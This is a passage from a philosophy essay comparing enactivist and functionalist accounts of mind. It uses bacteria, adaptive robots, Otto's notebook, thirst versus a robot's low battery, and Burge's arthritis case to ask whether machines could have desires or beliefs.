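The main argument for that claim comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared an animal with a target-seeking torpedo. Both have senses and a means of moving, and both correct their course by feedback. But a machine exists whether it is running or idle, while an organism must stay active to exist. Jonas concluded that an organism is "concerned in existing" because it is under constant threat of extinction, a condition enactivists call precariousness. Ava's thirst is an obvious case. Her body is always losing water, and water is good for her because she would soon die without it.

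It isn't clear how Jonas gets from dependence to concern. A candle flame also exists only while it is active, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that fuels it, but nobody thinks that it wants wax. Enactivists have to say, at least, what an organism has that a flame lacks. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that the enactivist conclusion does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the theory it makes possible. In a conference abstract on value in enactivism, Barrett asks whether such arguments restore genuine purposes to biology or only explain more cleverly why organisms seem to have them.

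### Why self-production needs adaptivity

In 2002, Varela and the biologist Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis gives an organism purposes and a point of view. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that, under the definition of autopoiesis, a system either produces itself or does not, with no degrees in between.

Suppose that a cell survives as long as its energy reserve stays above 20 units. One cell has 60 units and is losing 5 a minute, while another has 60 and is gaining 5. Both are producing themselves now, so they are doing equally well by the definition of autopoiesis, although the first will die in eight minutes if nothing changes. Death does not provide a standard of better and worse either, because everything that happens before the reserve reaches 20 is compatible with self-production, and afterwards there is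 no cell for anything to be bad for.

Di Paolo added a further property, adaptivity. A system is adaptive if, in some circumstances, when its state gets near the edge of the range in which it can survive, it

- distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the edge from tendencies that lead away from it, and
- acts to slow or reverse those that lead towards it.

The cell that is losing energy is adaptive if the loss triggers a response, such as swimming or burning less fuel, before the reserve falls to 20. A cell that survives a shortage only because it began with a large reserve is robust but not adaptive. The response requires no inner picture of the surroundings, because the cell can register how hard it is working to stay within its limits. For an adaptive cell, a shortage can be mild or severe, and one remedy can be better than another. The flame is not adaptive, because it burns in the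 same way until the wax runs out.

Because of additions like this one, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) say that a common name for the school, "autopoietic enactivism", can be misleading. The original theory of autopoiesis included neither adaptivity nor an account of agency.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which applies them to language models, lists three: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

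The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and swims off in a random direction. Receptors on its surface compare the current concentration of certain chemicals with that of a few seconds earlier. When sugar increases, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in directions that lead to sugar. It gradually moves toward higher concentrations of sugar, although it has no map and cannot steer.

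On this account, an individual produces itself through its own activity. The bacterium builds its membrane and replaces its proteins, so its boundary with the surrounding liquid does not depend on where an observer draws it. With the office agent, the observer has to choose, and one engineer might count the payment service as part of the system while another might not.

The normativity condition requires the system to generate its own norms or goals, by which its actions can succeed or fail. The bacterium needs energy to keep producing itself. If it swims toward a poison, it fails by its own standard, regardless of what a biologist wants it to do.

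To meet the asymmetry condition, the system must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings and sustain it. When a current carries a bacterium towards sugar, the bacterium interacts with the water but isn't doing anything. When it swims, it turns its flagella with energy from its own metabolism and changes how often it tumbles. The sugar affects the bacterium too, but the interaction is asymmetrical because only the bacterium regulates it.

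The textbook bacterium may not meet the normativity condition. The American biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest, and that mutants unable to use a sugar still swim towards it. The receptors evidently respond to the chemical regardless of how well the metabolism is working. If so, the swimming does not meet Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, and the best explanation of why the bacterium *should* approach sugar is that doing so helped its ancestors. That is Millikan's kind of explanation, which enactivists hoped to do without. Enactivism is a good fit for cells whose metabolism helps to steer them. Some bacteria do steer partly by their own energy level, and in 2010 Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a simulation of a cell whose metabolism directly controls its swimming.

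### Habits and other norms

Survival explains why Ava needs water, but not why she prefers water from the fridge to tap water. It also does not explain why people care about chess or punctuality, or why some smoke. If all norms came from staying alive, a smoker's craving would be a malfunction, and it would be hard to see how a cigarette could seem good to her.

Enactivists reply that patterns of behaviour can maintain themselves much as bodies do. Whenever Ava goes to the fridge after work, she strengthens the brain connections that will lead her there tomorrow, and she puts the bottle back where she will look for it. The habit may fade if she stays with a friend for three months, so it is precarious in its own way, and events can be good or bad for it. A broken fridge disrupts the habit even though Ava won't die of thirst. Similarly, a cigarette is good for a smoker's habit even though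 it harms her lungs.

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) consider self-sustaining patterns of this kind a possible basis for values and norms, and propose that engineers design artificial agents around them. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain error by how activities fit together. In their example from developmental psychology, an infant who has repeatedly found a toy under cloth A watches an adult hide it under cloth B and still reaches for A. On their account, the infant is mistaken because its goals and ways of acting are not coordinated, and they explain this without appealing to evolution.

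This extends the theory well beyond bacteria, perhaps too far. A nervous tic also reinforces itself, but we would not normally say that anything is good *for* a tic. An enactivist can answer that a habit has norms only as part of the wider network of activities that make up someone's life, but then most of the explanation comes from the network rather than the habit. Because the account of habits does not involve metabolism, it also allows that a robot could have norms of this second kind without being alive, if its ways of moving sustained one another and would decay without practice.

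### What an enactive machine would need

Froese and Ziemke set out requirements for building a machine with a perspective of its own. The first is "constitutive autonomy", which means that the machine must generate its own identity, at some level of description, under conditions in which it would otherwise fall apart. The second is adaptivity. They argue that sense-making needs both, but do not claim that the two are enough for intentional agency.

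Froese and Ziemke consider whether a machine could have adaptivity alone, using a hypothetical robot from a paper by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart. The robot must keep moving about on a table without falling off. Bourgine and Stewart counted it as cognitive because it uses its sensors to satisfy these constraints. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. It would then count as cognitive only until it crossed the middle, although crossing would make no difference to it. The example shows that an arbitrary rule does not become the robot's own just because the robot obeys it. It is less convincing for the rule against falling off the table, since a fall might wreck the robot.

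The first requirement rules out the usual ways of building robots, because a designer who specifies the parts has already decided what the system is. Artificial evolution, in which a program copies and varies the controllers that score best, does not help either, because somebody has to specify in advance what kind of thing the program copies. Engineers would have to design an environment in which an agent assembles itself, and then hope that it behaves as they want. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI. Most companies would find such a machine a poor investment because it would not survive being switched off.

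### Robots with their sensors swapped

The best-known experiments towards meeting the second requirement are Di Paolo's simulations, which he first described in 2000 in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*. He had in mind people who wear goggles that distort what they see, who stumble at first but after a while can get around again. People can hardly have evolved to cope with such goggles in particular, so their ability to adjust presumably comes from something more general.

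Di Paolo simulated a simple wheeled robot with a light sensor on each side and a small artificial neural network as its controller. The robot had to approach a light, and after a time that light vanished and another appeared elsewhere. Each artificial neuron had a range of acceptable firing rates. While a neuron's rate stayed within this range, its incoming connections stayed the same. When the rate left the range, a rule changed the strength of those connections until the rate returned. Artificial evolution selected robots that were good at finding lights and whose neurons mostly stayed within range.

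He then swapped the left and right sensors, which no robot had experienced during its evolution. According to Froese and Ziemke, the robots at first turned away from the light. This pushed their neurons' firing rates out of range, and the connections between neurons changed until the rates settled. By then, some of the robots were approaching lights again. The same mechanism also allowed the robots to adapt to other unfamiliar disruptions.

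Nobody had programmed the robots to detect or correct for swapped sensors. They recovered because evolution had linked stable firing with successful light-seeking, so they could not easily regain one without the other. Their recovery shows that a system can repair its behaviour by regulating something internal, without a model of what has gone wrong. But the link arose by chance, and only some robots had it. In others, the neurons could return to stable firing while the robot kept avoiding the light.

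By enactivist standards these robots still lacked constitutive autonomy. Di Paolo chose the acceptable range of firing rates, and if a robot's neurons stayed outside it, the only consequence was that the robot's connections kept changing. The robots did not make their own parts or need light to go on existing. Froese and Ziemke therefore classify them as systems that regulate themselves by somebody else's standard. A functionalist might be more willing to attribute a desire to the robot, because it has a state that makes it approach lights, persists through a disruption and leads it to the same goal by a new route. Bennett's test for desire required something like this and did not specify where the goal had to come from.

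### Perception without metabolism

Many philosophers associate the word "enactive" with a different theory, which the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë published in 2001. They held that seeing is a way of exploring the surroundings, and that it depends on knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. If Ava walks towards the bottle, its image in her eye grows. If she turns her head to the left, the image moves to the right. Different regularities apply when she touches the bottle with her eyes shut, which on this theory is why touching feels different from seeing. This knowledge is practical, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and Ava may not be able to put it into words.

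A machine could meet this standard much more easily than the biological one. It needs movable sensors and must have learned how their readings depend on its movements, but it does not have to grow, repair itself or be at risk of ceasing to exist. O'Regan and Noë used a missile guidance system to introduce the idea. The image of the target aircraft gets larger when the missile speeds up and shifts when it turns, and the guidance system is attuned to these changes. O'Regan and Noë did not say that a missile sees as people do, because they thought that visual awareness also requires using this mastery in thinking and planning.

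Jonas had used almost the same weapon to show what a machine lacks. For that reason, Froese and Ziemke object that the sensorimotor theory does not explain why anything would matter to the perceiver. The objection seems fair if the theory is meant to explain desire. A theory of perception may not need to explain why things matter, since a robot could conceivably perceive a bottle without wanting a drink. A camera-carrying robot with enough practice might therefore satisfy the sensorimotor condition for perceiving where the bottle is, but biological enactivists would still deny that it was thirsty.

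### Could non-living matter maintain itself?

Functionalists can object that enactivists have described one more kind of organization. The account of the cell fits the pattern of Lewis's definitions:

*There are a process x and a boundary y such that x produces y, y holds the ingredients of x together, and each would soon cease without the other.*

This sentence does not mention carbon or proteins. If self-maintenance is what matters, anything with the right organization could have it, and enactivism becomes a version of functionalism with an unusually demanding functional role.

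Enactivists can accept much of this. Varela said that his definition of autonomy applied to systems "living or otherwise", and Froese and Ziemke wrote design principles for a machine that they presumably thought possible. They define life as constitutive autonomy together with adaptivity, so by their definition a plastic machine with both would be alive. The objection then shows that life does not require a particular chemistry, but it does not refute the connection between life and mind.

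Some enactivists concede less, holding that the organization has to exist in real materials that tend to decay, and that a computer simulation of a cell may be no more self-producing than a simulated storm is wet. Froese and Ziemke report that opinion is divided on whether a computer model of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous. They also allow that the material may matter, since some kinds of self-maintenance might need the energetic properties of real chemistry. This is an empirical suggestion that nobody has shown to be true.

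EcoBot-II is a robot that gets its electricity from microbes digesting unrefined biomass. Froese and Ziemke decline to call it metabolic, because the robot does not produce itself, and they agree with its builders that it is a partnership between a machine and some microbes. Yet they point out that if such a robot could gather enough food, its foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power its foraging. The two processes would depend on each other much as a cell's membrane and metabolism do. The phrase "at some level of description" in their first requirement seems to allow such a system to qualify. Engineers may welcome that, but it exposes enactivists to Block's charge of liberalism, since a sufficiently inventive observer could find mutual dependence in many things, including a market or a lake.

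The objection succeeds, I think most philosophers would grant, against anyone who says that only biological matter can have a mind.

It does not help show that existing machines have desires, since they neither produce themselves nor fall apart when idle. It also does not resolve the main disagreement. A functionalist thinks that a state that starts a search for water and ends when water arrives can be a desire, whether or not the searcher's existence depends on finding water. An enactivist thinks that without that dependence nothing is at stake for the searcher, so it has no desire. They can agree about everything that bacteria and robots do, so observing that behavior will not settle the disagreement.

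### From sugar to debts

The other objection is that this account starts from bacteria and does not explain how an organism could have a belief about a debt. A bacterium responds to sugar that touches its receptors, but no sense organ responds to the loan that Ava intends to repay, which is an agreement made last week about a payment next Friday. Her belief that she owes fifty pounds can also be false, and it logically implies that she owes more than forty. A bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical does something bad for itself, but this does not mean it has a false belief. Repaying the money also does not help Ava survive, since she could eat slightly better if she kept it.

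Habits close some of the gap. Ava may be in the habit of paying people back, and she may feel uneasy when she hasn't. But a habit of handing over money on Fridays doesn't distinguish repaying a debt from giving a gift, and Ava can intend to repay her first loan before she has any habit of repaying. The infant who reaches under the wrong cloth is closer to Ava than a bacterium is, because the infant is reaching for a toy that is out of sight. But the toy, unlike a debt, is still in the room.

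Froese and Ziemke never claimed to have explained such beliefs. They expected enactivists to add further requirements as they studied emotions, goals and social life. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that basic minds have any content. Gallagher distinguishes their school, "radical enactivism", from the autopoietic one. In their view, minds acquire content only with shared social practices, where most enactivists also look for an account of debts.

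If sense-making is only a foundation, however, enactivists need a separate argument that every belief must rest on it. Humans were living organisms long before they lent one another money, and each person feels hunger before learning to count. This shows how people came to have beliefs about debts, but not that sense-making is part of those beliefs. Thirst is different, because it is hard to explain why Ava wants water without mentioning her body's needs. Enactivists therefore have a much stronger case that machines cannot want a drink than that they cannot believe an invoice is unpaid.

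## Whether the body is only part of the role, 1998 to 2014

A functionalist and an enactivist can both say that Ava's body is part of her desire for a drink. The functionalist means that her body helps to fill a role that something else could also fill, while the enactivist means that she has the desire only because she is a living body that keeps itself going. *Representational pull, enactive escape velocity* calls the first view "embodied functionalism" and contrasts it with enactivism. Between 1998 and 2014, starting with an example about a notebook, philosophers argued over whether embodied theories contradict functionalism or only extend it.

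### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, and that the entry is part of his belief.

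They prepare for this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. If a player had a brain implant that did the turning, we would count its work as part of her thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button. Their general claim, the parity principle, is that any process in the world that we would readily call cognitive if it went on in the head is part of a cognitive process.

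They list four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

- He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and that is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the last condition, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally. Ava's phone reminder about the fifty pounds fails the first condition. She would repay her colleague without looking at it, so it supports her intention but isn't part of it. If her memory were as bad as Otto's and she checked the phone before every payment, there would be a much stronger case for counting the reminder as part of her intention.

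The argument is functionalist because it depends on what the entry does, not on where or what it is. "What makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays," Clark and Chalmers write. Inga's memory and Otto's entry each combine with a desire to see the exhibition and lead to a walk to 53rd Street. Otto has to read and Inga does not, but the Terminator, the robot in the film, also recalls facts by seeing them displayed in front of him, and they are still his memories.

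This goes further than giving mental states wide roles. On Harman's view, the role of Ava's desire includes the water outside her, but the state that fills the role can still be in her brain. Otto's notebook is part of what fills the role of his belief. Clark and Chalmers illustrate the difference with Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto inside the skin but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to a different street from Otto, whereas Ava and her double on Twin Earth make the same movements.

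The office agent's database meets the conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. The agent checks the database before every payment, gets an answer at once, accepts it, and itself made the entry for invoice 41. However, Otto already wants to see the exhibition and understands what he reads. Clark and Chalmers assume a believer and explain how his beliefs could extend into a notebook. If nothing in the office system understands the entry, adding a database will not give it a belief.

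### Coupling and constitution

From 2001 the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accused defenders of the extended mind of mistaking coupling for constitution. Otto's brain and his notebook affect each other, but two things can affect each other without either being part of the other. Wheeler defends extended minds in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010), but he accepts this principle. Most people need pen and paper to do a hard multiplication, and he agrees that even this dependence isn't enough to make the paper part of their thinking.

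*Extensive enactivism* (Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin, 2014) describes two conditions of their own that Adams and Aizawa proposed for cognition. It must involve content that does not derive from convention or from somebody else's interpretation, and it must consist of the right sort of causal processes. The ink in Otto's notebook fails the first condition because it has meaning only through the conventions of English.

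A defender can answer the charge about coupling by saying that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because its entry plays the role of a belief, not because it interacts with him. The interaction is only how the entry comes to play that role. On derived content, Wadham's *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* reports Clark's example of a Martian whose biology lets it store images of pages it has seen. The words in those images have their meaning by convention, but the images seem to belong to the Martian's memory. I suspect few readers find this decisive, since Adams and Aizawa could say that the Martian remembers how the page looked and has to read the image again before it believes what the page says.

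Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, answered the charge with a simulation. They artificially evolved pairs of round agents that found each other by sound. Each agent had two motors, two sound sensors and, in the end, a single artificial neuron. On its own, such a neuron can only settle at a fixed level of activity, because a smooth system needs at least two variables to oscillate and three to behave chaotically. But when two agents met, they spiralled together and collided, and their neurons' activity rose and fell in a pattern that never exactly repeated.

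To check for chaos, the researchers calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two almost identical starting states drift apart. A positive value indicates chaos. The exponent was 0.091 for a neuron in an interacting agent and −0.414 for the same neuron in isolation. When the researchers let the agents pass through each other instead of colliding, the activity settled down. They concluded that the interaction partly constitutes the neuron's activity.

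The simulation is good evidence that nobody could explain what the neuron does by studying it alone. But a pendulum also behaves differently when it hangs from another pendulum. It swings regularly by itself, whereas the pair can move chaotically. We don't conclude that the upper pendulum is part of the lower one, or that either has anything mental about it. Froese and colleagues describe a whole with properties that its parts lack, and a critic can accept this and still ask why the whole should count as a mind.

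Another proposal was to ask which parts belong to the mechanism that produces a cognitive process, as a biologist asks which parts belong to the mechanism of digestion. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* credits a version of it to Kaplan in 2012. Hutto and colleagues doubt that identifying mechanisms can settle the question. An engine is one of the mechanisms involved in driving, but driving does not happen inside the car. We have to decide which activity is cognitive before we can look for its parts.

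In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, Adams and Aizawa called the bare possibility of extended minds a familiar consequence of functionalism, and did not dispute it. But they held that human cognition in fact takes place only in neurons, because distinctive high-level processes should have equally distinctive processes beneath them. The lens of the eye bends light much as a glass lens does, but the chemistry is quite different from the retina inwards, and they thought cognition begins there. Wheeler replied with an example from biochemistry. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but the two kinds are unrelated in sequence, differ in shape and use different reactions. So a distinctive function can have more than one physical basis. This refutes the general principle, but it doesn't show that any human mind actually extends beyond the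 brain.

### Sprevak's dilemma

Robert Rupert looked more closely at the differences between Otto and Inga. People remember pairs of words better if they make up their own connections between them, which psychologists call the generation effect. As Wheeler recounts, Rupert pointed out that a notebook would not show this effect if an experimenter had written the connecting sentences in it. Rupert concluded that notebooks and human memory are different kinds of thing.

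Clark replied by imagining a Martian whose memory lacks these quirks but who is otherwise psychologically like us. It would be chauvinistic to deny that the Martian remembers anything, so we should not require the quirks of Otto either.

Mark Sprevak turned this reply against its author in 2009. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A functionalist who wants to credit Martians with beliefs has to describe the role of belief coarsely.
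2. On a coarse description, it makes no difference whether the state that plays the role is inside or outside the skin.
3. For each condition that Clark puts on the notebook, we can imagine a Martian who believes something without meeting it.
4. So the conditions are not necessary, and people have beliefs wherever suitable information is within their reach.
5. That is absurd, so a functionalism loose enough to admit Martians is false.

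Otto's having accepted the information in the past may not be necessary for him to believe it. If a Martian hatched with facts about its planet already in its head, we would probably say that it believed them. But if we dropped the other conditions too, Ava would believe everything in an encyclopedia that she owns but has never opened.

The argument is a serious problem for anyone who defends Otto by Clark's method. But Wadham observes that this method tests features one at a time, asking of each whether a believer could lack it. A game can lack rules, opponents or a winner, but an activity that lacks all three is hardly a game. Lewis required only that *most* of the everyday platitudes be true of a state. A functionalist of his kind can therefore admit the Martian, who lacks one or two typical features of belief, and exclude the encyclopedia, which lacks nearly all of them. Wadham objects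 that Clark's and Sprevak's arguments both rely on an assumption about mental kinds that common-sense functionalists reject.

*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* proposes another solution, in which functionalists can give one account of what it takes to have psychological states at all and a stricter account of human belief. Human belief might require links to consciousness or deliberate judgement, while Martians have their own family of interrelated states. An entry in a notebook might then belong to neither family. The proposal suits the question about machines because it allows a machine to have a mind without having any state of exactly the human kind.

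### Clark and Wheeler on what a body does

In 2008 Clark described a disagreement among people who all called the mind embodied. On one account, the body is part of a larger mechanism for thinking, along with the brain and surroundings. If Ava counts on her fingers, she uses them to keep track of the number, and beads on a wire would work just as well. On the rival account, the body contributes something that nothing else could, so creatures with different bodies must have different minds. Clark preferred the first account. He thought a body matters because of what it does, for instance connecting perception with action.

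The philosopher Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, uses the example of artificial limbs to support Clark's side. The brain keeps track of the body's parts, and with practice it can count a prosthetic hand as one of them. An experienced pool player likewise feels the ball at the tip of the cue. Wolfendale infers that a lived body, the body as one acts and perceives with it, need not be biological.

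If bodies matter for what they do, functionalism can include them with only a small change, as Wheeler shows. The traditional definition links mental states to *sensory* inputs and *behavioural* outputs, which suggests that the mind lies between the eyes and the hands. Wheeler refers instead to the inputs and outputs of the system, and leaves open where the system ends. The page that Otto reads, which is an input on the traditional definition, may then be a state within the system. Clark called this position extended functionalism. Functionalists still have to say where the system ends, so Block's dilemma about inputs and outputs is no easier, but they no longer have any reason to treat the skin as a boundary.

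### Shapiro's case against neutrality

Shapiro defended something closer to the rival account in *The Mind Incarnate* (2004). He first argued against multiple realizability. Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, are not two ways of removing a cork, because the difference in metal has no effect on how they work. A waiter's corkscrew with a single lever and a winged one with two levers do work differently, but they have little in common except that both remove corks, and there are no interesting laws about that.

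Shapiro applied the same reasoning to the claim that silicon and neurons could realize the same mental state. If the silicon works the same way as the neurons in every respect that matters, the case resembles the steel and aluminium corkscrews and is not multiple realization. If it works differently, we have no reason to expect a shared psychology beyond the bare function. This weakens a famous argument for functionalism, but it does not rule out machines having mental states. A machine that copied the relevant workings of a brain would have the same states, whether or not philosophers called it a different realization.

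His other target was the idea that minds are neutral about their bodies, so that a human mind could exist in almost any body that kept its brain supplied. Hearing is a clear counterexample. When a sound comes from the right, it reaches the right ear first, and the brain uses the delay to judge the direction. If the ears are a distance *d* apart and the sound comes from a distant source at an angle φ from straight ahead, the delay is approximately

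t = d sin φ / c,

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. (The formula ignores the way sound bends around the head.) With ears 0.2 metres apart, a sound at 30 degrees produces a delay of 0.2 × 0.5 / 343 seconds, or about 0.29 milliseconds. Now suppose that a surgeon could move Ava's brain into a head twice as wide. A delay of 0.29 milliseconds would then come from a sound at only 14.5 degrees, but her brain would still place it at 30 degrees until it had readjusted.

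So Ava uses the width of her head to work out where a sound comes from. Shapiro argued that much of human perception depends on the body in this way. Vision, for example, relies on having two eyes a certain distance apart and on moving the head. He concluded that a creature with a very different body would have a different perceptual psychology.

A functionalist can accept the calculation and dispute how to describe it. If the role specifies ears 0.2 metres apart, only creatures with heads like Ava's have the process. If the distance *d* is a variable that each creature's brain learns, an owl or a robot can have it. If the role is only to locate sounds, a creature that used a single moving ear would qualify too. Wolfendale also uses the distance between the ears to distinguish conditions that enable a capacity from constraints on the form that thought can take. Two mathematicians with quite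 different senses can work on the same theorem. Shapiro's case is strong for human hearing and vision, but it gives less support to claims about states further from perception, such as Ava's belief that she owes fifty pounds, which does not depend on the width of her head.

### Thirst and a low battery

The same difficulty arises when we ask whether a robot could share Ava's need for a drink. Philosophers call the level of detail in a functional description its grain. The table describes thirst at three levels of detail, each adding to the one before, and compares it with the state of a robot whose battery is running down.

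| What the role includes | Ava's thirst | The robot's low-battery state |
|---|---|---|
| A shortage of something the system needs causes a state that makes it seek more, and getting more ends the state | Fits | Fits |
| The shortage also slows the use of what is left, and the state ends before the supply has fully recovered | Fits, because her kidneys hold back water and drinking relieves her before most of the water reaches her blood | Fits if the robot slows its motors and stops searching once it has plugged itself in |
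| The supply is water, a hormone carries the signal to the kidneys, and the mouth goes dry | Fits | Does not fit |

Ava and the robot share a state at the coarsest level of description, in the first row, but not at the finest, in the third, although nothing about either of them has changed. Two people who agreed on every fact about thirst and batteries could therefore disagree about whether the robot is in the same state as Ava, because they described her state in different detail.

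Adding detail to the role does not always exclude machines. The middle row adds facts about how the state works, and an engineer could build a robot to match them. The last row excludes the robot because it names a particular liquid, hormone and organ. A functionalist can therefore have a detailed theory of thirst that leaves out the materials. The role could even include self-maintenance, since that is a form of organization.

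How finely we describe a state matters less for Ava's intention to repay her colleague than it does for thirst. Her stomach may tighten when she thinks of letting her colleague down, and a fine-grained description of her state could include that. But someone who calmly transfers the money on Friday because she owes it intends to repay it just as much. It is much harder to think of a bodily detail that is essential to intending to repay a loan than of one that is essential to thirst.

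### What could fix the right grain

Clark appealed to everyday psychology to argue that the roles should be coarse. Ordinary people recognize memory and belief by what they lead someone to do, without knowing about the generation effect. But ordinary people disagree about Otto. Hutto and colleagues quote Chalmers's admission that common sense may be against the extended mind, in which case he would revise common sense. They object that common-sense functionalists have no authority for their definitions except common sense. Clark's appeal to everyday psychology cannot justify coarse roles if everyday psychology doesn't support them.

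Rupert thinks scientific psychology favours the finer description, but how much detail psychologists need depends on what they are studying and why. Someone studying human memory needs to account for the generation effect, while someone comparing people with birds might set it aside. Similarly, a doctor treating dehydration has to know about the hormone, but a shopkeeper can predict who will buy cold drinks on a hot day without knowing about it. By 2011 Clark doubted that science would settle the dispute in any straightforward way, because scientists would start from examples of cognition they had already chosen.

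Wheeler proposed finding an account of cognition that does not mention location, and then seeing which things satisfy it. He compares this to equality before the law, where the same legal standard applies to two citizens and neither is the standard for the other. In the same way, we should not measure Otto's notebook against the details of Inga's brain. This is a fair reading of parity, but the account still has to be found. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, argues that parity and functionalism cannot support the extended mind without an independent standard for what is cognitive, and that they are superfluous once there is one. Wheeler reports a similar complaint from Mark Rowlands. One side insists on fine detail, the other dismisses it, and functionalism cannot settle which is right.

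Perhaps different questions call for different levels of detail. On the general reading of the question about machines, the description has to cover people, dogs and any Martians, so it must be fairly coarse. On the full reading, it should also include the hormone and the dry mouth. Enactivists will not accept this settlement, however, because they would include sense-making even in the general description.

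### A mark of the cognitive

Hutto and colleagues raise a different objection to functionalism. They use the term "mark of the cognitive" for an account of what separates cognitive processes from all others. On the usual account, a process is cognitive if it involves representational content. A functionalist who agrees with radical enactivists that basic cognition has no content can still claim that certain causal roles are cognitive, but has no way of saying which.

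They argue that neither kind of functionalism can fill the gap. The scientific kind says only that some roles or other define mental states, and needs a theory of cognition to specify which. The everyday kind credits people with a theory of inner causes that, in their view, people do not hold. They think that when we ordinarily talk of someone seeing or remembering, we are talking about what that person does in the world, and we draw no exact boundary around it. They conclude that basic minds are "extensive", involving the surroundings from the start and not only when somebody uses a notebook.

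Some of their evidence comes from research on animals. Anthony Chemero surveyed 116 papers on how animals explore objects and found that most did not describe the objects in enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiments. An animal explores an object differently if it can climb on it, so psychologists cannot explain exploration without describing the objects. A theorist of embedded cognition would agree, but could still deny that the object is part of the animal's mind.

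I think the best functionalist answer is to keep representation. Wheeler regards extended functionalism as neutral about representation, but functionalists need not give it up. Everyday psychology defines beliefs and desires partly by their contents. Using Harman's, Millikan's or Dretske's theory of content, a functionalist can require that a belief represent something, respond to evidence about it and combine with desires to guide action. Most causal roles, including those in a climbing frame, don't meet these requirements.

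The answer is only as good as the theory of content behind it, and it may not cover skills such as catching a ball, where it is unclear whether people represent anything. But the objection was about basic minds, and Hutto and Myin accept that people's beliefs about debts have content, which they trace to shared practices. They therefore disagree with the functionalist about whether a system could acquire such content without those practices, and this is the point in dispute when we ask whether the office agent believes that invoice 41 is unpaid.

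## Language communities and shared practices, 1979 to 2026

Ava learned what a debt is from other people, whose ancestors had been lending and repaying money for centuries. Functionalists and 4E theorists can agree that her belief about the fifty pounds depends on this history. Many functionalists treat the community as part of the surroundings that determine what her belief is about, so a machine might get the contents of its beliefs from the same community. But many 4E theorists hold that she has such beliefs only because she takes part in the practice of lending and repaying, so a machine would have to take part in it too.

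### Arthritis in the thigh

In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a fair amount about it. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor answers that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man takes the doctor's word for it and asks what is wrong with his thigh, then. Burge's argument has three steps:

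1. Before the man saw the doctor, he believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, and this belief was false.
2. Now imagine the same man, with the same body, history and sensations, in a community where "arthritis" also covers pains of this kind in the thigh. There he says something true.
3. In that community, neither he nor anybody else uses the word for arthritis. His belief there is about some broader condition, so it differs in content from the belief in step 1.

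On Twin Earth the liquid in the taps was different. Here the only difference is in how other people use a word.

The case works with debts too. Suppose Ava thinks that a loan creates a debt only if somebody writes it down, and so tells her colleague that she owes him nothing. He explains that a spoken agreement is enough, and she accepts this. It seems natural to say that she was wrong about debts, rather than right about something else, written debts, for which she used the same word. Philosophers call her attitude deference. She uses the word with the meaning it has for others and lets people who know better correct her.

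Some critics replied that the man was wrong only about a word. Burge answered that the man doesn't see it that way, since he doesn't protest that he meant something else by "arthritis". This is good evidence about how people ordinarily report beliefs. A functionalist who wants to predict behaviour can still say that the man has something in common with his counterpart in the other community, because both go to the doctor and point at their thighs.

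Burge's case looks promising for machines because the man had the concept of arthritis despite understanding it badly. Gaps in the office agent's grasp of lending would therefore not prove that it lacks the concept of a debt. But the man in Burge's case already had many beliefs and belonged to a community of speakers, and it is much less clear whether a language model belongs to one.

### Names and chains of use

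Names are the simplest example of borrowed meaning. In lectures he gave in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of speakers. Somebody gives a child a name, other people pick it up, and each new speaker uses it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. A speaker at the end of the chain can know almost nothing about who or what the name refers to. Someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli, and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta, can still report correctly that the others were talking about Botticelli.

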